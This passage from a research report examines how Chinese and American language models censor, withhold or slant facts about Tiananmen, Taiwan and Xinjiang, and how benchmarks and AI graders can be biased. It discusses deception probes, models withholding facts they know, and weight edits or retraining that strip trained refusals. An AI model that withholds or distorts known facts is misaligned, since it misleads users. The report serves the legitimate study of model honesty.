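| Qwen3-32B | 86% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69% | 3% |

The researchers chose the threshold so that a probe would flag only 1% of ordinary chat, but such a setting can work badly on a new subject. A tester who relied on it for questions about Tiananmen would wrongly accuse Qwen3-32B, the larger model, of dishonesty in 43% of its truthful replies. Perhaps the probe partly detects political sensitivity, which true and false replies about Tiananmen share. A probe also can't reveal what the true answer is, only that the model's activity resembles the activity that accompanies false answers.

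A more direct check is to question the model's version from before post-training, if the developer has published it. The blog analysis *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* reports that this version of Qwen3.5-9B accurately answered questions about the Tiananmen killings, which would mean that it had learned the facts during pretraining.

### Models also leave out facts that nobody censors

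Hidden knowledge is common on non-political subjects. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures what a model knows by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The ranking can be based on the model's outward behaviour, such as the probability it gives each answer, or on its internal activity. In all three models tested, the internal ranking revealed more knowledge than any outward one, by 40% on average. With a gap of that size, a model that scored 50% on the outward measure would score 70% on the internal one.

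*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found a similar gap in Meta's Llama3-8B, using facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The model's most probable answer was correct 17.2% of the time, but the correct answer was among its five most probable 57.9% of the time. For instance, a model might name Seattle as the capital of Washington State while also giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer.

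The second figure probably overstates what the model had learned. A model that knew only the names of ten cities in Washington State could put the capital among its top five half the time by chance. The tester would need to subtract these lucky guesses before treating the rest as knowledge.

These findings complicate the case against the Chinese models, because some of the facts that Casademunt and colleagues recovered might have been hard to elicit even without censorship. All 90 of their questions concern sensitive subjects, so the results don't show how many more facts the same methods would recover about a subject such as French politics. Recovered facts count as withheld whatever the reason, but attributing all the withholding to political training requires a comparison with control questions. The content of a reply can also help show why a model withheld a fact. When Qwen3-32B answered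 a question about Uyghur culture by praising the Chinese government's commitment to protecting it, the reply did not look like a failed attempt to remember something.

### When retraining may teach the fact

Training a censored model on accurate articles about the Tiananmen killings may teach it the facts. If it then answers questions about the killings correctly, that is weak evidence that it already knew the facts and was withholding them. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by training on unrelated examples. A tester who has to use political material could train the model on some of the facts and test it on others, though the model might infer a few of the untaught facts from the ones it learned.

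Failed retraining is no easier to interpret. In *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, a hobbyist reports that a retrained model passed 19 of 29 test items, only two more than before retraining. The same data had brought a Qwen3.6 model to 28. Six of the items it failed concerned the Tiananmen killings or their censorship, and it got each one wrong in all three attempts. Even before retraining, it had correctly answered items on Liu Xiaobo and the Xinjiang camps.

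Alibaba may have removed more text about Tiananmen from Qwen3.8's training data, which would leave a real knowledge gap, or it may have made the restriction harder to undo. The hobbyist's results fit both explanations, and they come from a small, informal test.

A test of the same model by the company Interpretic AI seems at first to support the second explanation. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the company asked Qwen3.8-27B Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese. Another language model classified 98 of Qwen's 113 answers to politically sensitive questions as censored. After Interpretic AI edited Qwen's weights, the number fell to four.

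But the grader checked for censorship, not errors, so a model with a knowledge gap could pass by inventing a fluent account of events. Interpretic AI itself cautions that a substantive answer may be wrong. The company has also published no paper or code for the edit, so outsiders can't check whether it taught the model anything new.

### Whether Qwen has "no memory" of Tiananmen

This phrase from CBS News would need support from a hidden-knowledge test. The article opens with the more limited claim that Qwen "doesn't acknowledge" events such as the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. That could reflect either a knowledge gap or withholding.

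*Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) describes similar research from the same month by Hirundo, a company that tests and modifies open-weight models. This may be the research CBS News reported, but Mills does not link the two. The Qwen model Hirundo tested deflected questions about Tiananmen Square and denied that Uyghur forced labour camps exist. Nearly nine in ten of its replies on sensitive subjects showed censorship, political bias or propaganda. That figure combines several kinds of reply and does not separate facts the model had learned from facts it had not.

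In a separate test, Hirundo gave Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, further training to suppress such replies. Their share fell from 46.6% to 4.0% on the company's own set of 500 questions. As with Interpretic AI's edit, this shows that the model now answers differently, not that its new answers are correct or that it knew them before the change.

The evidence suggests that Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 withhold facts they know. The Tiananmen killings were one of Casademunt and colleagues' 12 subjects, and models from both generations stated many more of the facts in the key once the conditions changed. But Alibaba can change the training data with each release, so Qwen3.8 could have a knowledge gap about Tiananmen. Testing for one would require the same methods and a check of each recovered fact.

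## Why does the same model answer differently in another language?

Asking in another language is one of the easiest ways to get a different answer from a language model. In Chinese, Mistral Medium denied that the Xinjiang camps existed, but it never did so in English or French. The model comes from a French company, so China's rules for its own companies can't be the direct cause.

A model may answer differently in another language for three main reasons. It may have seen too little text in that language to learn a fact, or to recall it when asked in that language. State-controlled media may have written much of the text available in that language. Or the model may use the language of the question to guess who is asking, and adjust its answer to suit that person.

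Each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the model had little training text in the language, it should give wrong or missing answers on any subject, including ones no government cares about. If the training text includes state media, political answers should be more favourable to the government. If the model responds to clues about the user, naming the user's country should change its answers even when the language stays the same.

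### Facts that don't carry over

Most German filmgoers could find out who dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German (Tobias Meister), but few texts in other languages mention him. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) collects 384 questions of this sort, each about a subject with a Wikipedia article in only one of 12 languages, and translates them into the other 11. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, which did best overall, answered correctly in both the original language and the translated one 41.6% of the time. When it answered correctly in the original language, it also did so in the translated one only 65% of the time.

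The second figure was 23.5% for a small version of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 and 17.2% for Olmo 2, an American model of similar size. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 knew more facts, but beyond a certain size they were not much better at using them in other languages. A fivefold increase in size added only about seven percentage points.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, put the same questions to newer models that reason before they answer. They compared questions in the same script (writing system) as the fact's original language with questions in a different one:

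| Model | Country | Correct, same script | Correct, different script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | China | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 29.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | United States | 24.6% | 18.5% |

All three models lost six or seven points when the script changed, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 points in a statistical analysis that allowed for question difficulty and how well each model read each language. Sharing a language or a language family made no significant difference beyond that.

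Names written in different scripts cause part of the difference. A model that learned about Liu Xiaobo from English text has to connect the English spelling of his name with the Chinese characters before it can use that knowledge to answer a question in Chinese. When Bandarkar and colleagues started a model's reasoning with the key name in its original script, accuracy rose by about two points on questions that crossed scripts and by half a point on the others.

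Often the model has the fact in its weights but has trouble recalling it. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told six models, including Qwen3-235B, to consider where a fact came from, choose a language and work through the question in that language before answering. This raised accuracy on the *ECLeKTic* questions by 15 points, compared with only six for reasoning in the question's own language. The gain was about as large for facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact in a language even when text in that language contains it.

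A model may carry over very little of what it knows about a subject into a language whose training text never mentions it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an English model whose pretraining was continued on Persian text, with every mention of the people and things it would be tested on removed. The model then showed very limited signs of being able to use its English knowledge of those subjects in Persian. Chinese censors similarly remove mentions of some subjects from the Chinese web, though less thoroughly, and text from Taiwan and Hong Kong fills some of the gaps.

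A shortage of Chinese text could explain why a model doesn't recognize a minor dissident when asked in Chinese. It is a less convincing explanation for subjects such as the Tiananmen killings, which people outside mainland China have written about at length in Chinese. It also doesn't explain why the answers shift toward praise for the government, since a model with too little information should guess or admit ignorance.

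### What state media add to the training text

Waight and colleagues attribute that praise largely to state media, based on six linked studies published in *Nature* in May 2026.

They began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or that had appeared on Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared extensive wording with at least one of these articles. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this material.

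The training data of commercial models is not public, so the researchers tested them with 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of state media. They gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. These rates suggest that some of the training data came from state media, but they don't show how much.

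The most direct evidence that training text affects a model's answers comes from an experiment on Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or general web text. After only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if nothing had changed. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

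The training also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with Simplified Chinese. This fits the finding that facts carry over more easily between languages that share a script. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because Llama 2 was trained on the state's articles last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. The model is also small, and the researchers say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

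With commercial models, the researchers could only compare the answers. In November 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the replies so that nine research assistants couldn't tell the original language. On questions about China, the assistants judged the reply to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't more positive about everything in Chinese.

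In 2024 the researchers used AI judges to extend the test to GPT-4o and two Claude models. The judges picked the Chinese version's reply as more favourable to China between 69% and 88% of the time. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

People everywhere might write more kindly about their own country, which would produce the same result without any state control. The last study helps to test this. In early 2025, Waight and colleagues compared answers in English and the national language for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. Where it was freest, the two languages gave similar results, or the national language was slightly less favourable. Ordinary patriotism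 should have made the national-language answers more favourable in both groups. But this is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom may differ in other ways, such as how much their people publish online.

The models in these audits are now old, but newer models show the same main results. In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit*, also part of the researchers' online follow-up, repeats the 37-country comparison and again finds more favourable answers where the press is less free.

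Unlike the original studies, both follow-ups exclude any question that a model refused in either language. In the 37-country test, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. DeepSeek's result therefore covers only about two-thirds of the questions and probably leaves out many of the most sensitive ones.

### When a favourable answer is also false

All these audits measured tone, and a favourable reply can be entirely true. The judges also had to choose between two replies, so a slightly warmer adjective counted as much as a denial that a massacre took place. The 75.3% is the share of comparisons that the Chinese version won, and it doesn't measure how large the differences were.

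Tone and error are related, though. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate world leaders, then tested whether the models agreed with false claims about those leaders. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek agreed more with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated more favourably. The link was weaker for falsehoods that attacked a leader. A study of tone can therefore suggest where errors are likely, but it doesn't replace checking the facts.

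*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot tested, did so 50% of the time in Mandarin and 30% in English. Each chatbot gave only 20 replies per language, so DeepSeek's difference amounts to four replies. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did slightly worse in English than in Mandarin, which could easily be chance.

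One of the claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot rejected it in English but confirmed it in Mandarin, citing Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Lin and Blachez think such sources explain why the answers differ between languages. They also say, citing the *Nature* research, that state media phrasing overlaps with almost a quarter of training text about Chinese leaders and institutions, but that was the highest figure for any keyword, not the overall rate.

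A chatbot that searches the web may repeat state media because it favors pages in the language of the question, not because of its training data. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two Wikipedia pages about the same subject, one in English and one in another language. The researchers had altered the English page so that the two disagreed about a detail such as a name, a number or a date. The models mostly followed the page in the language of the question. They had seen both pages, and the researchers had picked facts that the models were unlikely to have learned in training, so neither missing information nor state media can explain the pattern. A chatbot that treats search results the same way could repeat Xinhua to a Chinese speaker and Reuters to an English speaker, even after finding both.

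### Clues about the person asking

A question in Simplified Chinese probably comes from someone in mainland China, and a model might adjust its answer accordingly. Ozerov, at Vals AI, tested this by keeping the questions the same and adding a statement that a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan was using the model. Some models gave answers more favourable to China when the company was said to be in mainland China than when it was said to be in the United States.

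This is good evidence that the models can use such information, because one sentence about a company doesn't change what the model has learned. It is weaker evidence that they infer a country from language alone. If that inference explained the whole language gap, the gap should disappear once the prompt includes the user's location. If an American company's questions still got more favourable answers in Chinese, the rest of the gap would have to come from the training text or some other cause.

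Ozerov also found that language affected Chinese models much more than American ones. State media on the open web can't fully explain this, since American companies train on the web too. Chinese companies may use more Chinese text, or they may concentrate their political training on Chinese questions because Chinese officials review the models. The second explanation would fit two other results. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far more party talking points in Chinese than in English, and Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models they tested refused somewhat less often in English.

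Asking a model a question in Chinese doesn't give it a generally Chinese point of view. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared how ten Chinese models, ten American models and thousands of people from both countries answered two surveys about values. Every model answered more like the Americans. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly. If models adjust to a presumed Chinese user, they seem to do so mainly on political subjects.

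Researchers can compare how a model answers different audiences, without translating the question into another language, by asking it in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. People in mainland China use Simplified characters, and people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) describes trying the same questions in both scripts. The replies in Simplified Chinese tended to leave out human rights abuses and other subjects that China censors, while those in Traditional Chinese were more critical. But this was an exploratory test for a larger study, and Ahmed and Knockel did not measure the difference.

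Ozerov found a difference in the same direction in 2026, but it was small for open-ended questions and much larger for multiple-choice ones. The small gap makes sense if state media's influence spreads between the scripts, as it did in the Llama 2 experiment. The comparison can't separate the effect of the training text from that of the presumed user, because traditional characters resemble the writing of a freer press and also suggest that the user lives in Taiwan or Hong Kong.

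### Language compared with the model's origin

To compare the effect of the question's language with that of the model's country, Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, gave two American and two Chinese models writing tasks, such as a letter or a report outline, on 60 political issues. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. An AI model then judged whether each text was favourable, neutral or critical. This table shows the share of texts that were entirely favourable to the subject:

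| Model | Issues about China, in English | Issues about China, in Chinese | Issues about the US, in English | Issues about the US, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% | 10.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% | 10.7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% | 4.1% | 9.2% |

On issues about China, both American models wrote more one-sided praise in Chinese than either Chinese model did in English. Lim and Röttger measured the distance between the models' positions, with 0 meaning no difference. Changing the language shifted positions by 0.066 on average, and changing the model's country of origin shifted them by 0.056. Language mattered slightly more overall, mostly because of the issues about China. On issues about the United States, the model's origin usually mattered more.

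Part of the language effect may have little to do with China. When writing in Chinese, all four models also gave more one-sided praise on American issues, by 5 to 8 points. Subtracting that increase from the increase on Chinese issues leaves about 8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for Llama-3.3, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 18 for Qwen-3. The remaining effect is much larger in the Chinese models, which is consistent with Ozerov's findings.

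The subtraction is only rough, because the "American" issues came from Chinese news and included some that are really about China, such as its cooperation with Russia against the United States. Language had the larger average effect, but the model's origin made a clear difference on some of the most sensitive subjects. Lim and Röttger found the Chinese models more favourable or neutral, and the American ones more critical, on the treatment of Uyghurs and control over Tibet.

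### Why Reporters Without Borders found almost no difference

These results seem to conflict with tests by Reporters Without Borders, which put over 100 prompts on about 30 subjects to DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. Answers in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, so the organisation concluded that switching languages does not get around the censorship.

The two sets of results mostly measure different things. Waight and colleagues compared each model's answers in one language with its answers in another, so a model that gives the official line in both will show hardly any gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly fits this description. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones in 59% of comparisons, not far above chance, because its English answers already described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

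*Cross-Model Audit* avoids this problem by also comparing different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English, with odds of about 40 to 1 (a probability of about 98%) of beating the average entry. Waight and colleagues found a similar result for the older DeepSeek-R1, which was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts in both languages.

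Reporters Without Borders also chose subjects that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. It tested the companies' own chatbots, where filters and trained refusals can produce the same reply in several languages, and checked whether the replies refused or followed the official line. Two replies that both call the Xinjiang camps training centres would count as almost identical by that standard, even if a judge asked to choose between them would find one slightly warmer.

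The account settings may also have contributed. The testers set each account's location to New York and its language to Simplified Chinese. If they kept the language setting when they asked in English, French and Japanese, the chatbots could have had the same clue about the user every time.

The finding doesn't hold for all Chinese models. Kimi had a large gap between English and Chinese, and CEIAS also found large differences between languages in how often most of the models it tested inserted official rhetoric. Reporters Without Borders published examples rather than counts, so its tests are better evidence that these three chatbots censor in several languages than that they censor equally in each.

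### What a test in one language can support

A test in English may be a poor guide to what Chinese speakers see. In Lim and Röttger's English tests on issues about China, Qwen-3 wrote slightly less one-sided praise than Llama-3.3. In Chinese, it wrote almost twice as much. Someone who tested only in English could have concluded that the Chinese model was no more favourable to China than the American one.

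A test in one language can't establish a knowledge gap, because a model that can't say in Chinese who Liu Xiaobo was may answer correctly in English. That difference doesn't prove censorship either, because answers also differ by language on uncensored subjects, such as who dubs Brad Pitt in German. To show censorship, a tester would also need to ask in Chinese about equally obscure people whom nobody censors.

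## Do the questions and the answer keys favour one country?

The choice of questions and accepted answers can each disadvantage one country's models. Pan and Xu drew most of their questions from lists of subjects that the Chinese state had suppressed. These questions suit a test of Chinese censorship, but they can't be used to rank models by truthfulness in general, because they concentrate on the subjects that Chinese companies have most reason to restrict. The same models might well rank differently on 145 questions about local government in Sichuan.

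### Whose general knowledge?

Tests of general knowledge reflect where their authors found the questions, even though they look more neutral. MMLU, one of the most widely used, is a set of English multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to elementary mathematics. Developers often use machine translations of it to measure a model's ability in other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators examine 2,850 of the questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. These questions require the same knowledge after translation, so a model tested in Chinese may still be asked about American accounting rules.

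The 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested also changed places more often on the culturally specific questions. Compared with the models' ranking on a mixed sample, there were an average of 5.7 rank changes on these questions and 3.4 on the others. Some of this difference is probably noise, because there were fewer than half as many culturally specific questions, and rankings based on fewer questions are less stable.

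The shifts are larger when the questions originate in another country. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) is a Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's SimpleQA. ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k ranked 12th on the English test and second on the Chinese one, while GPT-4 fell from third to ninth. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both, so a strong enough model can overcome the disadvantage.

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *KoSimpleQA*, found a similar reversal with 938 questions about Korea. Meta's Llama 3.1-70B dropped from first place to sixth, and HCX SEED-14B, from the Korean company Naver, rose from eighth to first. They then translated the Korean questions into English and asked them again, which helps to separate the effect of the facts from that of the language:

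| Model | Country | Correct in Korean | Correct in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCX SEED-14B | South Korea | 31.6% | 8.5% |
| EXAONE 4.0-32B | South Korea | 17.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 3-32B | China | 10.5% | 14.5% |

HCX came last of the three models in English, where it declined to answer 44.9% of the questions, compared with 6.1% in Korean. Its correct answers in Korean show that it had learned those facts, apart from any it guessed. A tester who used English for every model in order to treat them alike would have badly underestimated what HCX knew.

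For *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources. The table shows how five of the 21 models tested did on these questions, using SimpleQA's main score. Scores are comparable only within a column, because each language has its own questions.

| Model | Country | English questions | Chinese questions | All 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
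| Gemini 3.1 Pro | United States | 74.9 | 56.8 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 58.8 | 44.5 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 60.5 | 50.9 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 58.4 | 11.3 | 49.0 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro-H | China | 53.3 | 55.7 | 44.3 |

GPT-5.5 beats Doubao on the English questions but loses to it on the Chinese ones. DeepSeek beats GPT-5.5 on both, but does worse overall across the 11 languages. Gemini leads every column, but the order of the other models depends on how many questions the tester takes from each place.

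If a Chinese model had scored as low on the American questions as Claude did on the Chinese ones, the result would probably arouse suspicion. But Claude declined 38.8% of all questions, far more than any other model, and gave the fewest wrong answers, so its caution may explain much of the low score.

Naver helped write the native Korean test, and ByteDance helped write *MSQA*, the other native test. This could favour their models, because a company may find it easier to think of questions on subjects for which it has also collected training text. It doesn't prove bias, though, and ByteDance's models did not come first even in Chinese.

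Wikipedia isn't a neutral source of questions either. *WikiOriginQA* (2026) compares questions drawn from different language editions. Most of the models tested, which included GPT-5, a Japanese model and several sizes of Qwen3, did better on questions from English articles. A test built from English articles may therefore raise the scores of models in general, not only American ones.

Translated tests can still be useful. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on machine-translated MMLU and on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. For Swedish university entrance and professional exams, tau was 0.89, which means the exams and translated MMLU agreed on which of two models was better roughly 19 times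 in 20. For questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, which means they agreed about three times in four.

The Swedish facts test was the only one with open-ended questions, so its format may explain some of the disagreement. Even so, questions about dissidents and dismissed ministers are more like questions about Swedish facts than like a medical exam, so a model's score on translated MMLU is probably a poor measure of its knowledge of these people.

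### What an answer key can settle

How much an answer key can settle depends on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Example | What the key can fairly require |
|---|---|---|
| Documented fact | Who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010? | One answer: Liu Xiaobo |
| Disputed fact | How many people did soldiers kill in Beijing in June 1989? | The main estimates and who made them |
| Legal or diplomatic position | Is Taiwan part of China? | An accurate account of who holds which position |
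| Value judgement | Should a government restrict protests to keep order? | Nothing: a tester can record the answer but not mark it wrong |

The second and third kinds cause most of the problems, because a key that accepts only one side's answer scores a political choice as if it were a matter of accuracy. A key that always rewards balance has the opposite fault, since it can treat a factual question as a matter of opinion. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which models read two countries' accounts of a historical event and chose one, or answered that both were equally correct or both were wrong. This method shows a model's preferences without a key, but if one account is false, "equally correct" is a factual error.

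### One position on Taiwan

Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Traditional Chinese and English for *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). A reply passes if it doesn't evade the question, acknowledges the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan's official name), and contains none of a list of phrases associated with Beijing, such as "One China principle" and "province of China".

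GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 failed every one. Country mattered less among the models in between. The Chinese model MiniMax M2 scored the same as xAI's Grok 3 (five in Chinese and six in English), and both did better than France's Mistral Large 3.

Ko applies the same rules to questions with documented answers, such as who the president of Taiwan is, and to questions on which governments disagree, such as which country Taiwan belongs to.

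Suppose a model replies that Beijing calls Taiwan an inalienable part of China and that Taiwan's elected government rejects this. The reply is true, but under the written rules it fails at once because it contains a listed phrase. A model would also fail for correctly reporting that the International Organization for Standardization lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China". Ko argues, perhaps rightly, that this label has spread into training data through airline and hotel websites, but a list of phrases can't distinguish a model that reports the label from one that endorses it. Something similar may have happened in the test, since the Western models' failed replies in Chinese often attributed Beijing's perspective to Beijing.

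There is still a good case for such a key. A school or ministry in Taiwan has reason to check whether a product will tell its users that their country doesn't exist. Taiwan has had its own government, army and currency for decades, so a key that gave equal credit to the claim that Beijing governs the island would reward a falsehood. Ko also publishes the questions and rules, so readers can see which position earns marks.

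The case against the key is that the score measures agreement with that position. If an official in Beijing wrote a key for the same ten questions, DeepSeek R1 would probably rank near the top and GPT-5.2 near the bottom with the same replies. A ranking by truthfulness shouldn't reverse when the marker's politics change. The key is therefore suitable for choosing a product for use in Taiwan, but not for deciding which country's models are more truthful. Scoring the documented questions separately would be a better way to compare truthfulness.

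The benchmark's claims about language are weaker. Ko reports language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the published scores differ between languages for only 12. With ten questions, most of the differences are one or two replies. The largest difference is for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046 for this, using an approximation that is unreliable when only four answers differ. An exact test gives 0.125, which isn't statistically significant.

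Ko suggests that DeepSeek may have trained the model to spread propaganda to foreigners, but calls the idea speculative. Another explanation is that the traditional characters led the model to tailor its Chinese answers to a user in Taiwan.

### A lean is not an error

With Vals AI's key, Ozerov set out to measure only how pro-China models are, not how truthful they are, and part of his definition refers to a "Western liberal-democratic perspective". Naming a viewpoint makes the marking more consistent, because whether a reply counts as "positive" depends on who is reading it. For example, a reader in Beijing could take a reply that the Chinese government keeps order by limiting protests as praise, while a reader in Berlin could take it as criticism.

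The drawback is that zero on the scale is neither the truth nor the average opinion of the world's population. A reader in Jakarta might put the neutral point somewhere else. The scale also combines facts with opinions, so separate scores for the factual questions would be more informative.

Answers that favour one country needn't be wrong. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models' opinions by asking them to agree or disagree with statements about disputes between the United States and China. They scored the answers from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-US). On the dominance of the dollar, the five Chinese models averaged −1.16 and the five American ones −1.02. National loyalty can't easily explain such close agreement. Both groups' answers may reflect the evidence, or the same text on the web.

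Guey and colleagues also paired each statement with its reverse, so a model that agrees with almost anything wouldn't look biased. Mistral Small agreed more readily than any other model, but its net score was only 0.05. Qwen3.6 Plus still scored −0.73 after the same correction.

A tester can also check whether a model is consistent, which doesn't require deciding which political answer is correct. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models descriptions of possible war crimes and other violations of international law, then swapped the names of the attacking country and its target. The facts stayed the same, so the legal analysis should have too. All seven models, from the United States, Europe and China, treated rival countries less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. On a 15-point scale, the difference ranged from 0.5 for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.1 for one of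 two Qwen3.5 models. This method doesn't show whether the analysis is correct, since a model can be consistently wrong.

### Do graders from different countries agree?

Most of these studies use a language model to grade the replies, and that model may itself be politically biased. Abboud and colleagues checked for this by having Claude Opus 4.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 score every pair of replies. GLM's scores showed 1.5 to 2.2 points more bias, but the two graders ranked the seven models almost identically and led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Claude's scores barely changed when the researchers hid the country names.

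An American and a Chinese grader can disagree about how much bias there is and still agree on which models have more of it. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, even if the rankings are. Graders from the same country can also give different results. For example, Claude and GPT-5.5, both American, disagreed about official framing in Yang and colleagues' study.

Graders are less likely to disagree when the marking is simple. In Guey and colleagues' study, the grader only had to match each free-text reply to one of the permitted answers, and an American and a Chinese model agreed exactly on 97.9% of 1,505 replies. Checking whether a reply names Liu Xiaobo is closer to this task than to judging the reply's tone, so the grader's country probably matters least for questions about documented facts.

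An American and a Chinese model can agree when grading answers and still share a bias. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, asked three American and three Chinese models to rate images of food, clothing and buildings, which is a matter of taste rather than fact, and compared the ratings with those of five American and five Chinese people. A model's country changed how close its ratings were to one group relative to the other by only about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. But all six models matched the Chinese raters better overall, largely because the models rarely gave low ratings and the Chinese raters were more generous on many of the disputed images.

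Human raters within each national group mostly agreed with each other, but the two groups' average ratings were almost unrelated, partly because the researchers had chosen images likely to divide them. A claim that a grader "agrees with humans" therefore means little unless researchers specify which humans.

Graders can also favour their own replies. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a model from the Canadian company Cohere rated its own political replies 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than two other graders did, while Gemini rated its own very slightly lower than the other graders did. Adding more graders does not fully solve this problem. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that models marking replies for safety disagreed substantially, and that the amount of disagreement varied with the language.

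### Finding questions that are harder for one group

If Chinese models do worse than American ones on a particular question, either they are weaker in general or something about that question puts them at a disadvantage. Psychologists who design exams distinguish these cases by looking for *differential item functioning*, which means that a question, or item, is harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability.

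The method builds on a model of how test-takers answer questions. CAISI used a simple version in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's skills. Each language model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If a model's ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (δ), the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If θ = 1 and δ = 0, it is 73%. The formula doesn't include the model's country, so using it means assuming that a question is equally difficult for every group.

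To drop this assumption, a tester can add a term γ for one group, which changes that group's chance of success to σ(θ − δ − γ). With θ = 1, δ = 0 and γ = 2, the chance falls from 73% to 27%, even though the models' ability is the same. A negative γ means the question is easier for that group. If a test contains many questions with a positive γ and the tester ignores the term, the group's extra failures will make its estimated ability too low.

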